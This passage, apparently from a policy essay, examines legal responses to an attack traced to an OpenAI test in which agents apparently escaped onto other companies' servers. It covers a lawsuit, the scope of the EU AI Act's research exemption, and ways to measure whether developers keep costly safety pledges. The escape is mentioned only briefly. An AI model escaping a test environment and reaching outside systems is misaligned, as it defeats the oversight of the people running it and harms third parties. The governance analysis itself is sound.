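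The suit also shows the limits of enforcing rules after the fact. A lawsuit can discourage future careless tests, but it can't prevent the attack that prompted it. California acted four months after the attack, and only once OpenAI had admitted its role. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, and a final judgment could take years, during which OpenAI may release several generations of models.

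The European Commission may act under the AI Act itself. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act might not cover the companies' tests because it exempts research.

The Act's text supports arguments on both sides. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell the model that was mainly responsible for the attack. But the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test that reached other companies' servers fits that description. OpenAI could reply that the phrase refers to deliberate trials, not escapes. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks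 from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. In addition, some of the agents ran on a model that was already on sale.

If the exemption covers such tests, Europe's strongest powers would apply mainly to products, where customers already have some control. Protecting people who aren't customers from the risks of unreleased models would then depend on pledges, the American laws and lawsuits after harm had occurred.

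### Watching what happens when promises become expensive

Developers keep many promises because keeping them is easy. To learn what binds developers, researchers would need to list every dated pledge and legal duty that frontier developers have taken on since 2023, then look for occasions when keeping one meant delaying a release or losing a large sale. For each occasion, they would record whether the developer kept the commitment, broke it, or rewrote it before having to accept the delay or loss. People who don't know which commitments are legally binding should judge how hard each one was to keep, because legislators often write into law what companies already do, and counting those easy duties would make the laws look more effective than they are.

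Researchers might have few cases to compare. If developers kept nine out of ten expensive legal duties but only four out of ten expensive pledges, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time even if developers were equally likely to keep both. Researchers would also need access to internal records, since a developer is unlikely to disclose that it skipped a safety test. Embedded evaluators could supply some of this evidence if their contracts allowed it.

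The new laws will create some checks. Once New York's 72-hour limit takes effect in January 2027, an investigator could compare when staff understood an incident, according to the developer's logs, with when the company reported it. In 2028, the first Illinois audits will show how often developers depart from their own frameworks, and officials could ask a second auditor to repeat a few of the audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

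A Commission order to restrict a profitable model would be an even harder test. If the developer complied and its rivals faced the same rule, that would be strong evidence that law can hold developers to commitments they would otherwise abandon. If developers paid small fines and continued as before, or classified every embarrassing event as too minor to report, the laws would need larger penalties and broader definitions before customers could rely on them. If companies repeatedly kept expensive pledges that nobody could enforce, even while competitors pulled ahead, the case for binding rules would be weaker than Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge suggests.
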